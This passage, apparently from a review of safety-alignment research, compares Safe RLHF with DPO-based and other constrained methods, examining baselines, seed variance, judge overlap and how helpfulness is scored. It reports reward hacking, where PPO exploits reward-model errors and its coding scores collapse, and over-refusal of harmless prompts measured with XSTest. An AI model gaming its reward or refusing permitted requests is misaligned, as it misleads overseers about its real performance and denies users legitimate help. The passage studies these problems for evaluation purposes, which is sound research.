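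These results are hard to reconcile with the original study. Huang and colleagues found that a weight of 2 improved MoCAN's average safety score by more than 5 points. In the retest, the average at that weight was only about half a point better than the average for the SFT model in the main comparison. The teams used different cost models as judges, so their scores are not on the same scale. MoCAN may also have learned to score well on the cost model that labeled its training data without becoming much safer by other standards. But GPT-4 Turbo was not used for that labeling, and in the original study it also rated models with larger weights as safer. A different copy of Alpaca or a problem in the rerun could explain the remaining discrepancy.

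Until someone finds the cause, MoCAN is weaker evidence against Safe RLHF than SACPO or SafeDPO.

### Repeat runs and training time

Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed. Kim and colleagues trained Safe RLHF and SafeDPO with three seeds each and report the following means and standard errors.

| Method | Helpfulness | Average cost (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 4.38 ± 0.11 | −6.23 ± 0.13 |
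| Safe RLHF | 3.25 ± 0.54 | −2.66 ± 0.63 |

Safe RLHF varied about five times as much as SafeDPO on both measures. Safe RLHF's helpfulness score of 4.23 in the main comparison table was a point above its three-seed average, so the table probably shows one of its better runs.

Three runs are too few to settle which method is more helpful. The 95% confidence interval for Safe RLHF's average helpfulness is about 0.9 to 5.6, which easily includes SafeDPO's score. The two methods' intervals for average cost do not overlap, so SafeDPO's advantage in safety is better established.

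SafeDPO also trained much faster. Training the language model took 23 minutes (1,388 seconds), compared with just over nine hours (32,957 seconds) for Safe RLHF on the same machine. Safe RLHF spent most of that time generating and scoring new answers. It also needed about 37 minutes to train its reward and cost models.

A researcher could therefore train about 25 DPO models in the computing time of one Safe RLHF run, enough to try five values of $\beta$ with each of five learning rates. Kim and colleagues instead gave every DPO variant the same $\beta$ and learning rate, so they did not use the computing time they saved to tune these baselines.

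### Fairness to Safe RLHF

SafeDPO also ran Safe RLHF using the official code and published settings, except that it cut the batch size to 8 to fit training in memory. Smaller batches make each update noisier, which may have lowered Safe RLHF's scores and contributed to the differences between seeds. Settings that work for a larger batch may also be wrong for a smaller one.

A weakened Safe RLHF would make SafeDPO's lead look too large, while untuned DPO baselines make Safe RLHF look better than it should. Safe RLHF's 13-point lead over harmlessness-only DPO could therefore be too small or too large, although the margin experiment suggests that the weak baseline mattered a lot.

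The SACPO study does not have the batch-size problem because it compared its method with Beaver v1, which Dai and colleagues had trained and selected themselves. Its main weakness is its small test, while the SafeDPO study used nearly ten times as many safety prompts. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, it is significant that both found a DPO-based method at least as good as Safe RLHF. Still, both teams were promoting their own method and had more reason to refine it than to improve Safe RLHF.

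These experiments also replace PPO with DPO at the same time as they replace the adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight or reordered pairs. A win for SafeDPO or SACPO therefore shows that a developer can do without the whole Safe RLHF procedure on this data, but not whether the multiplier helps a developer who has already chosen PPO.

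## Does Safe RLHF beat well-tuned RLHF?

Safe RLHF probably does not beat well-tuned RLHF, on the evidence so far. It beat the PPO baselines that its own developers trained, but another group ran ordinary PPO on the same public dataset and got a model that scored as both safer and more helpful than the released Beaver. But that group did not retrain Safe RLHF, and none of the studies discussed here tunes both methods with equal effort on the same data.

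### The baselines in the Safe RLHF study

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with several other PPO runs, using GPT-4 to judge each model's answers against Alpaca's.

One baseline was conventional RLHF, in which crowdworkers gave each pair of first-round answers a single overall preference and PPO trained the model on those preferences. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

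This baseline differs from Safe RLHF in both its labels and its training method. Nobody told the crowdworkers to put safety first, and if they often chose useful but harmful answers, PPO trained the model to do the same. The result is a good argument against vague labels, but it does not show that a single ranking is not enough to train a safe model.

The fixed-weight baseline is a closer match. It used the same reward and cost models as Safe RLHF, but PPO maximized $r - \nu c$ with a weight $\nu$ that never changed. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights:

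| Weight on cost | Cost's share of the training signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | 1% and 33% | Too little weight on harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | 50% and 67% | Smaller improvements than Safe RLHF's |
| 5, 10 and 100 | 83%, 91% and 99% | Too little weight on helpfulness |

This comparison is the study's best evidence for the adaptive multiplier, since little else should differ between the runs. In theory, though, a fixed weight can reach the same ideal model, so Safe RLHF's lead must come from the choice of weights or from how training went.

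The grid is coarse in the range that matters. Only two of the seven weights gave a reasonable balance, and Dai and colleagues tried nothing between 0.5 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 5. They drew a curve to summarize what fixed weights achieve. If the curve is accurate, a finer search would only have moved the baseline along it, without reaching Safe RLHF. But seven runs are weak evidence for a curve, especially as Kim and colleagues later found that Safe RLHF's results vary considerably between random seeds.

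Other settings may also have put the baselines at a disadvantage. Dai and colleagues list learning rates, KL coefficients and SFT-loss weights for the three Safe RLHF runs but not for the baselines, and they don't describe tuning these settings for the baselines. The fixed-weight formula also doesn't scale the KL penalty with the weight, so if every run used the same KL coefficient, the penalty was about 100 times weaker relative to the combined score at a weight of 100 than at 0.01. The runs with large weights may therefore have failed partly because the model drifted too far from Alpaca.

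Changing the weight during training could still help in ways that theory about the final optimum doesn't cover. Safe RLHF can penalize harm heavily early in training and then ease off, which a fixed weight can't do. Dai and colleagues explain their result this way, and they may be right, but confirming it would take repeated runs over a finer grid of fixed weights.

Another run kept the constraint but replaced the cost model's score with a safety classifier's output, and it reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. Some of Safe RLHF's success therefore comes from its cost model, which any PPO baseline could also use.

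### PPO on a safety-first ranking

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, built a clearer single ranking from the public Safe RLHF labels. They applied two rules to each pair:

- If both answers are safe, prefer the more helpful one.
- Otherwise, prefer the less harmful one.

They then trained one reward model on this ranking and ran ordinary PPO, with no cost model, cost limit or Lagrange multiplier. The starting models were LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca's examples. They scored the results with Peking University's released reward and cost models, which they did not use in the PPO or DPO training.

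In the table, helpfulness is the difference between a model's average reward and Beaver's. Iterative DPO repeatedly generates new answers, ranks them with a learned reward model and trains on them.

| Pretrained model | Method | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Safe RLHF (released Beaver) | 0 | −6.59 | 89.6% |
| LLaMA 7B | SFT | −2.26 | 0.78 | 46.5% |
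| LLaMA 7B | DPO | −2.70 | −6.38 | 93.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | Iterative DPO | −2.79 | −11.86 | 100.0% |
| LLaMA 7B | PPO | +0.66 | −10.22 | 98.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | SFT | −2.12 | 0.00 | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Iterative DPO | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |

The LLaMA 7B rows are the fair comparison, because Beaver starts from the same pretrained model. PPO gave harmful answers 1.4% of the time, compared with 10.4% for Beaver, and scored 0.66 higher on helpfulness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer an answer with that much more reward about 66% of the time.

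PPO also did better by Safe RLHF's own standard, the highest reward within the cost limit. Both models' costs were far below even the stricter limit of −3 used in the later rounds, and PPO had the higher reward. The full objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which Xu and colleagues do not report for either model, so PPO may have gained some of its reward by moving further from its starting point.

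This result changes how to interpret the single-preference baseline in the Safe RLHF study. Both groups ran PPO on a single ranking, but only the rule-based ranking consistently put safety first, and only the PPO model trained on it became very safe. The labels may therefore explain much of the difference in safety, but possibly not all of it, because the two groups also used different PPO code and settings.

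The comparison is limited because Xu and colleagues tested the released Beaver without retraining it and do not say which round it came from. Safe RLHF might also have done better with their PPO improvements. The scores on this dataset come only from learned models. If Beaver was trained against those same models, it had an advantage, which would make PPO's lead more impressive.

### The settings that mattered for PPO

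Xu and colleagues found three changes that improved PPO. They tested them on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about a chatbot's helpfulness and harmlessness, and on programming problems. They did not repeat these tests on the Safe RLHF data.

- Advantage normalization rescales the estimates of how much better or worse an answer did than expected, which keeps the size of the updates steady.
- A larger batch averages each update over more answers. The basic version used 64, and the default in the main experiments was 512.
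- A moving reference model slowly follows the model in training, so the KL penalty does not keep pulling it back to the original SFT model.

The table adds the changes one at a time. The programming column gives the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

| Model | HH-RLHF reward score | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
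| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Tuning made PPO helpful instead of harmful on programming, but on dialogue it added only 0.012 to a gain of 0.174. Safe RLHF's task is much closer to dialogue, so these three changes alone probably do not explain why this PPO model did so much better than the earlier baseline.

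The KL coefficient mattered more on dialogue. PPO scored 0.718 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 0.629 at 0.2, losing nearly half its gain over SFT. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.05 made almost no difference, and even removing the penalty lowered the score only to 0.705. A penalty that is slightly too strong can therefore make PPO look poor. Because loosening the penalty had little effect, a looser penalty is unlikely to have held back the fixed-weight runs at 1 and 2.

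Another possible explanation is that Beaver was trained with an SFT loss that pulled it toward Alpaca's example answers, while Xu and colleagues left this loss out. Alpaca's answers were often short, so dropping the loss could make a model more helpful, but neither group tested its effect separately. A fair rerun would use the same SFT loss for both methods or tune it for each.

### How the starting model and data change DPO

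DPO was far more sensitive than PPO to the starting model. In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama 2 version of Alpaca on the safe answers in the dataset before preference training. They also removed pairs whose answers had the same safety label.

| Method | Starting model | Pairs removed | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Alpaca SFT | None | −4.19 | 55.4% |
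| DPO | Alpaca SFT, then safe answers | None | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO | Alpaca SFT, then safe answers | Both harmful | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| DPO | Alpaca SFT, then safe answers | Both harmful and both safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| PPO | Alpaca SFT | None | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO | Alpaca SFT, then safe answers | None | +4.47 | 99.6% |

Extra fine-tuning raised DPO's share of safe answers by 16 points, while PPO's was already close to 100%. It also made both methods' answers more helpful. A paper that starts DPO directly from Alpaca could therefore report a very weak baseline without making an obvious mistake.

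Xu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the answers in the dataset and the answers the starting model would give. The DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. Suppose a starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the dataset says only that A is better than B. DPO can reach its minimum loss with a model that gives A 10% of the time, B never and C 90% of the time, although nobody rated C. PPO's KL penalty rules this out, because the starting model gives C no probability. Real models give almost every answer some probability, so the problem is usually milder. Training on the dataset's answers before running DPO reduces it further.

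The choice of pairs mattered even more than the starting model. With the pairs of two harmful answers removed, DPO was 2.46 points more helpful than Beaver but less safe, giving safe answers only 80.8% of the time. The remaining data follow the same rules as SafeDPO without its margin, a version that roughly matched Safe RLHF in Kim and colleagues' test. In both tests, reordered data made DPO competitive, but the balance between helpfulness and safety differed.

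Also removing the pairs of two safe answers, the only remaining pairs in which helpfulness decided the winner, made DPO much safer and much less helpful. It had the same effect on PPO, which fell to 8.04 points below Beaver on helpfulness and often refused to answer. The matching scores show that Xu and colleagues used this heavily filtered version of DPO in their main Llama 2 comparison. Their main table therefore understates how helpful DPO can be, though the more helpful version is also less safe.

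The DPO search varied only the batch size, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and the learning rate at $10^{-6}$, the same conservative settings that Kim and colleagues used. PPO's lead over DPO may be partly due to the greater effort put into PPO.

### A change to DPO worth 37 points

A small change to the training data can change a DPO baseline's results even more. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced POET, which cuts both answers in a pair to the length of the shorter one and then runs DPO as usual.

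POET gives more weight to the opening words of an answer, because a language model that has begun to comply with a harmful request is likely to continue. Standard DPO adds up the change in log-probability over every token (a word or piece of a word) in each answer. If a refusal has 60 tokens and a harmful recipe has 300, DPO can lower its loss by making words near the end of the recipe less likely, which does little to stop the model from starting it. POET would compare only the first 60 tokens of each answer, where the model either refuses or begins to help.

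Xiao and colleagues trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, treating the safer answer in each pair as the preferred one. They tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, and judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier.

| Starting model | DPO, safe answers | DPO with POET, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 45.2% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 78.3% | 87.3% |

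Both gains are far too large to be explained by which 500 prompts were chosen. The starting model mattered almost as much as POET, since ordinary DPO was 33 points safer when it started from Llama 3 than from Mistral. A paper that compared a new constrained method with the 45.2% model could report a very large improvement that a few lines of data preparation would nearly have matched.

Xiao and colleagues prove that an idealized form of training on equal-length openings has the same optimal model as standard DPO. The gain therefore probably comes from how training proceeds in practice, as with SafeDPO's margin. The gain also depends on the better answer remaining better after truncation, which seems likely when one answer opens with a refusal.

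These safety tests did not measure helpfulness, and a model that refused every request would score 100% on AdvBench, so the higher scores may partly reflect over-refusal. The standard DPO runs may also have been weak. For their main experiments, Xiao and colleagues took the learning rate and $\beta$ from earlier work on general helpfulness, and they describe no separate search for the safety data. POET makes a strong case for testing several versions of DPO, but it does not directly compare them with Safe RLHF.

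### RePO: a different constraint under PPO

RePO, the per-answer method from *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, also uses PPO. It splits each training batch into safe and harmful answers, training only for reward on the safe ones and adding a penalty for cost on the harmful ones. The penalty's weight rises whenever harmful answers remain, up to a maximum, and never falls.

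On prompts for which Alpaca already met the average limit, Safe RLHF still gave harmful answers to about a third of the prompts in each batch near the end of training, across five seeds. RePO gave only a few harmful answers per batch of 128.

The table gives the final results. Helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
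|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | RePO | +0.16 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO was the safest method from both starting models, according to both the cost model and GPT-4. It also kept or slightly improved helpfulness, while Safe RLHF reduced it. Penalizing individual harmful answers therefore seems to work better than limiting average harm.

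The RePO paper describes its comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of that penalty alone, but other settings also differed. In the Llama 3.2 runs, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. RePO also scaled the reward to a twentieth of its usual size, which made harm count for much more, and the settings listed for Safe RLHF include no such scaling. Safe RLHF's multiplier had a minimum of 1 in these runs, so training could not recover helpfulness by lowering it toward zero after the model met the limit.

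In its Alpaca experiments, the RePO paper compares RePO with published Safe RLHF and SACPO models. The appendix describes the Alpaca model as based on Llama 2, but links to the version based on the original LLaMA. If the description is right, RePO started from a better pretrained model than Beaver did.

The RePO study's main limitation for judging ordinary RLHF is that it includes no plain PPO or DPO baseline. Xu and colleagues' PPO model gave safe answers 98.6% of the time according to a Peking University cost model, slightly more than RePO's 96.08%. The test conditions differ too much to rank the two, but there is no sign that RePO's constraint was necessary to reach this level of safety.

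### Constrained RLHF at a larger scale

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) compared constrained RLHF with PPO and DPO on a far larger model, Llama 3 70B. They used a method called Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO) to fine-tune the model for five tasks at once: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, user engagement, and resistance to harmful requests.

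It works as follows:

1. Sort the prompts by task.
2. Generate one or more answers to each prompt and score them with that task's reward model.
3. Check each answer with that task's judges. Some judges are simple programs that run code or check a mathematical result. Others are language models that look for safety violations, factual errors or needless refusals.
4. Make answers that pass every check and have a high reward more likely. Two of the three versions also make failing answers less likely.
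5. Combine the updates from all the tasks, using preset weights.

The method of Xu, Helenowski and colleagues applies its limit to every answer. It has no Lagrange multiplier because they consider such multipliers hard to tune. Ramirez and colleagues defend adaptive multipliers as a way to avoid tuning, so even supporters of constraints disagree about whether multipliers save work.

One version of CGPO is close to ordinary reinforcement learning on a carefully built score. If $\bar y$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt, the score before a correction for drift is

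$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every check,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An answer that passes always scores above 0, so it beats any answer that fails. An answer as good as the baseline scores 0.5. Scoring answers by their gap from a baseline also makes scores comparable across prompts, so one prompt with unusually large rewards cannot dominate training.

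Two of CGPO's three versions beat PPO and DPO on all the benchmarks in the study. The gains over PPO were 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, which has harder technical questions. They were smaller on a coding test (5%) and on tests of instruction following, mathematics and science knowledge (about 2%). PPO's coding scores fell sharply partway through training, while CGPO's kept improving. The researchers attribute the drop to reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit errors in its reward model.

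These results show that constraints can help models much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, but the main gains are in ability rather than in reducing harm. Much of the benefit may also come from better information, since a judge with access to the correct answer to a math problem gives CGPO a signal that a reward model trained on preferences often lacks. CGPO also has separate settings for each task, such as how far the model may drift and how many answers to generate. A PPO run that used the same checks in its reward, had its own settings for each task and stopped before its coding scores fell would be a much stronger baseline.

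## Is the rise in helpfulness real, or does it come from the scoring?

The rise is partly real, but the scoring makes it look larger. Safe RLHF is modestly more helpful than Alpaca on harmless questions. The larger reported gains come mainly from prompts that invite harmful answers, where the result depends heavily on who judges and what the judge counts as helpful.

### Judges that resemble the training scores

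PPO can teach a model to exploit errors in its reward model, and a judge that makes the same errors will overrate the resulting answers. The reward model from the first round of Safe RLHF ordered 22% of test pairs incorrectly, according to Dai and colleagues.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, Safe RLHF's lead over SafeDPO in helpfulness depended on which reward model was used for scoring. They scored their models once with Peking University's released first-round reward and cost models, and once with the unified models. The first-round reward model has nearly the same training data, architecture and settings as the one they used to train Safe RLHF. With that model, Safe RLHF scored 10 on helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.346. With the unified reward model, they scored 4.23 and 4.61 respectively.

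The fall from 10 to 4.23 means little by itself because the two scores are on different scales. The first scale runs from the least helpful model to the most helpful, and the second from the SFT starting model to helpfulness-only DPO. Converted to the second scale, Safe RLHF's first-round score is 21.0, about five times its score with the unified judge, while SafeDPO's is only 2.5. The scores of harmlessness-only DPO and DPO-SafeBetter differ by less than a point between the two judges. The choice of judge therefore mattered most for Safe RLHF, the only model that had trained against a near-copy of the first-round judge.

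The safety scores show the same problem, but only in the averages. The first-round judge gave Safe RLHF an average cost of −11.8 and SafeDPO −7.7, which makes Safe RLHF look safer. The unified judge reversed the order, giving Safe RLHF −3.6 and SafeDPO −6.0. The harmless ratio, which is the share of safe answers, hardly changed between judges, going from 91% to 89% for Safe RLHF and from 96% to 97% for SafeDPO. Lowering the cost of an answer that is already safe improves the average cost but not the harmless ratio. The harmless ratio is therefore more reliable when the judge's scores resemble those used in training.

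The unified judges are only partly independent, although Kim and colleagues call them independent. Dai and colleagues trained them by the same method as the first-round judges, using labels from all three rounds of Safe RLHF, so the two sets of judges share some training data. Any errors they share would probably favor Safe RLHF, so its 4.23 may still be slightly too high. The DPO models were also trained on this project's labels, so the unified judges could favor all of these models over one trained on other labels.

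Other studies have a similar overlap:

- Huang and colleagues used the released first-round models both to label MoCAN's training pairs and to score the trained models in their model-based tests.
- In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues showed that Safe RLHF shifted Alpaca's reward and cost scores in the right direction, but they measured this with the reward and cost models used in training.
- *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* counts harmful answers during RePO training with the cost model that penalizes them. Its final tests also rely partly on the first-round cost model.

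All three studies also used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo as a judge from outside the project. Safe RLHF's headline gains over Alpaca were also measured by GPT-4 and human evaluators, so overlap between the judges and the scores used in training can't directly explain them.

### Refusals that count as help

GPT-4 has a different weakness as a judge of helpfulness. In the SafeDPO study, it scored each answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and most of the prompts invited harmful answers. The table lists the models from least to most helpful.

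| Model | Helpfulness (GPT-4, out of 10) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 4.25 | 53.0% |
| DPO, helpfulness rankings | 4.32 | 43.4% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 5.43 | 58.7% |
| DPO, harmlessness rankings | 6.69 | 83.8% |
| SACPO | 7.59 | 96.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 7.68 | 96.6% |
| P-SACPO | 7.69 | 94.1% |
| SafeDPO | 8.14 | 100.0% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99. Helpfulness-only DPO, which ranks first under the unified reward model, barely beats its starting model here. Harmlessness-only DPO was trained without helpfulness labels, yet GPT-4 rated it more than two points more helpful.

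Individual answers suggest why. One user asked for the best scams for taking people's money. Helpfulness-only DPO described eight kinds of scam, and GPT-4 gave that answer 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness under three sets of instructions. SafeDPO suggested legal ways to earn money, such as freelancing, and scored 8 to 10. The pattern also appeared with a milder request for ways to insult a "frenemy" without the person noticing. The DPO model's suggestions scored 2, 4 or 7, depending on the instructions, while SafeDPO's advice about setting boundaries scored 8 each time.

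GPT-4 could count safety when it scores helpfulness, because the helpfulness criteria it is given include politeness and do not exclude safety. The instructions for judging harmlessness also include helpfulness, because they state that an answer that is already safe should offer more helpful information. Dai and colleagues wrote the original versions of both sets of instructions, so their GPT-4 scores probably have the same problem.

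The instructions given to the judge also affect the size of the gain. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Safe RLHF with the SFT model on helpfulness. Safe RLHF won 85.5% of the comparisons under the instructions from the original Safe RLHF study, but only 67.5% under those from the MoCAN study. Harmlessness-only DPO had a higher helpfulness win rate than helpfulness-only DPO under all three sets of instructions they tested.

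GPT-4's preference is defensible, since many people would say that steering someone away from a scam is more helpful than explaining how to run one. But a helpfulness score based on that view partly measures safety, so a paper that reports gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness may be counting one improvement twice.

In early experiments for the SACPO study, GPT-4 rated harmlessness-only DPO and Beaver v2 as more helpful than Wachi and colleagues did. They therefore measured helpfulness only on harmless prompts. They also pointed out that most requests in real use are harmless.

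The order reverses on those harmless prompts, where helpfulness-only DPO beat Alpaca in 79.2% of comparisons and Safe RLHF, represented by Beaver v1, did so in 59.6%. The 95% confidence interval for Safe RLHF's win rate runs from about 51% to 68%, which is good evidence that some of its gain is real. But 59.6% is far below the 85.5% that Safe RLHF achieved on the mostly harmful prompts. The two tests used different Safe RLHF models and starting models, so the 26-point difference is only a rough guide to how much the scoring adds. Later rounds of Safe RLHF may also have produced models that are more helpful on everyday prompts than Beaver v1.

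### Human raters who set safety aside

Kim and colleagues also asked people to judge helpfulness without considering safety. They took the last 100 questions in the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test set and had each of three models answer every question twice. Five annotators who had passed a screening test labeled the answers. The researchers told them that helpfulness did not include "aspects of safety, such as morality and personal safety".

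| Model | Helpful answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 86.8% | 43.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 49.7% | 93.2% |
| SafeDPO | 49.9% | 94.3% |

These raters found the SFT model the most helpful by about 37 points, whereas GPT-4 had rated it the least helpful. With 200 answers per model, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Safe RLHF and SafeDPO scored nearly the same on both measures, so the raters did not confirm SafeDPO's 8-point safety lead under the unified cost model.

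The study illustrates the labeling rule with a frustrated pet owner who asks how to abuse the animal without anyone noticing. One answer explains how to hide the abuse. The other suggests taking breaks, breathing deeply and talking to friends or a professional. Kim and colleagues told annotators to label the first answer helpful but harmful, and the second harmless but not helpful. Under this rule, a model that stops assisting with harmful requests will score lower on helpfulness even if it offers sensible advice instead.

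The drop therefore does not mean that Safe RLHF's answers became useless. Of its answers, 49.7% were helpful and only 6.8% were unsafe, so between 42.9% and 49.7% were both helpful and safe. For the SFT model, the range is 29.8% to 43.0%. Safe RLHF's share was thus at least about the same as the SFT model's, and could be up to 20 points higher.

The helpful answers that Safe RLHF lost were also harmful. Such answers made up at least 43.8% of the SFT model's answers and at most 6.8% of Safe RLHF's. Whether this drop counts as a loss of helpfulness or simply as successful safety training depends on how helpfulness is defined.

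The question participants answered to produce these percentages is slightly unclear. Their form describes choosing the more helpful of two answers, but the results give the share of individual answers labeled helpful. This mismatch is unlikely to explain a 37-point gap, but it makes the percentages harder to compare directly with other human tests.

### Two definitions of helpfulness

The human evaluators in the original study reached the opposite conclusion, preferring Beaver v3 to Alpaca on helpfulness by a margin that implies winning about 89% of comparisons. Kim and colleagues attribute the conflict between their own human raters and the automated judges to the PKU-SafeRLHF labels, which they say often mark a constructive refusal as both safe and helpful. This explanation could also reconcile the two results here.

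The written labeling rules do not support this, because annotators are meant to ignore harm when they rank helpfulness. In the BeaverTails annotation guide, Ji and colleagues told annotators that law and morality are unimportant for this ranking and that what matters is "to get the job done". Dai and colleagues based their guides on this document, so the two groups' written definitions of helpfulness are nearly the same.

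The evaluators in the original study do not seem to have applied the definition strictly. They marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful but only 2.45% of Beaver v3's, so on at least half of the prompts, Alpaca's answer was harmful and Beaver's was safe. If they had always rated the harmful answer as more helpful, Beaver could have won no more than about 49% of the helpfulness comparisons. It won 89%, so it must have won at least 78% of the comparisons between a harmful Alpaca answer and a safe Beaver one.

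That estimate is approximate because the 89% comes from Elo scores instead of a direct count. Some of Alpaca's harmful answers may also have been short or badly written, so Beaver could have beaten them on quality alone. Even so, the evaluators must usually have found the safe answer more helpful, which fits the explanation from Kim and colleagues better than the written guide.

However, Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between the reward model's scores and the safety labels, so the helpfulness rankings used for training did not consistently favor safe answers. Training on these rankings alone also made the model more harmful in the SafeDPO study. People may have followed the guide more closely when ranking two answers from Alpaca than when comparing a harmful answer with one of Beaver's fuller refusals.

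The guide also ranks a refusal that includes advice, facts and moral guidance as safer than a flat refusal, though it accepts both as safe. A model trained only on the harmlessness rankings can therefore learn to give constructive advice, which GPT-4 and some people count as helpful. This may be why GPT-4 gave harmlessness-only DPO such a high helpfulness score.

In practice, some judges scored whether an answer did what the user requested, and others scored whether it was a good response overall. These standards conflict mainly when a request is harmful. For a question about cooking or grammar, doing what the user asked is usually also the best response, so harmless prompts measure helpfulness more clearly.

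The measured gain in helpfulness also depends on how the answers were judged. Evaluators in the original study compared two answers, so a slightly fuller answer could win every time. Annotators in the SafeDPO study decided whether each answer was helpful, so two adequate answers would count equally even if one was clearly better. Alpaca's answers tended to be short, so a model that wrote fuller ones could gain a lot in the original study's test and nothing in the SafeDPO study's.

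### Tests that separate helpfulness from safety

One way to separate helpfulness from safety is to compare helpfulness only when both answers are safe. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, to judge SafeDPO against each of the other methods, first on all pairs of answers and then only on pairs where both were safe.

| SafeDPO's opponent | SafeDPO's helpfulness win rate, all pairs | SafeDPO's helpfulness win rate, both answers safe |
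|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness rankings | 84.5% | 62.1% |
| DPO, harmlessness rankings | 83.4% | 82.3% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 65.9% | 59.7% |
| SACPO | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| P-SACPO | 70.8% | 68.2% |

Removing the unsafe answers cut SafeDPO's win rate against helpfulness-only DPO by 22 points. Much of SafeDPO's apparent advantage in helpfulness had come from safety. Its win rate against Safe RLHF fell by only 6 points, as expected when both models' answers are usually safe.

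The filter does not remove the problem completely, because GPT-5.1 may still prefer the more cautious of two safe answers to a harmful request. The filter also changes which prompts count. For helpfulness-only DPO, it keeps only the minority of prompts that the model answered safely, and these are probably the less provocative ones.

Testing the original claim requires comparing Safe RLHF with its starting model on pairs where both answers are safe. Kim and colleagues compared every method only with SafeDPO, so their results don't include this comparison. They do hint indirectly at how much the constraint reduces helpfulness. SafeDPO beat Safe RLHF and helpfulness-only DPO by similar margins, which suggests that those two models are about equally helpful when their answers are safe. However, the two margins come from different sets of prompts, and the SACPO study found helpfulness-only DPO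 well ahead on harmless questions.

Another test, XSTest, checks whether safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as one asking how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, and 200 harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues again used GPT-5.1 as the judge and counted partial refusals as refusals.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
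|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness rankings | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness rankings | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Safe RLHF refused only 8 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, so it did not become safe by refusing everything that sounded dangerous. DPO trained only on the harmlessness rankings refused 10, and it gave 163 safe answers to the harmful prompts, compared with 169 for Safe RLHF. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so XSTest shows no clear advantage for Safe RLHF over DPO.

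SafeDPO refused 31 harmless prompts, which is too many to be due to chance. But it gave no harmful answers to the 200 harmful prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. A developer might accept those refusals in a chatbot for children but not in one for novelists or security researchers.

XSTest shows whether a model tries to answer, but not whether the answer is good. A vague or incorrect reply to the *Call of Duty* question would still count as a success. The SACPO study does test the quality of ordinary answers, using AlpacaEval prompts, but only through GPT-4's comparisons.

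None of these tests directly measures whether the training weakened a model's reasoning or knowledge. GPT-4's instructions mention accuracy, but a judge can miss errors in a confident, well-organized answer. Dai and colleagues preferred judging answers to specific prompts because traditional benchmarks often fail to capture how well a model matches human values. That is a fair reason not to rely on benchmarks for measuring harm, but they would still be useful for measuring ability, since a mathematics problem or a factual question has a correct answer however helpfulness is defined. Running the same benchmarks before and after training would reveal any loss of ability that the helpfulness scores missed.

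## Do the gains appear when training starts from a stronger model?

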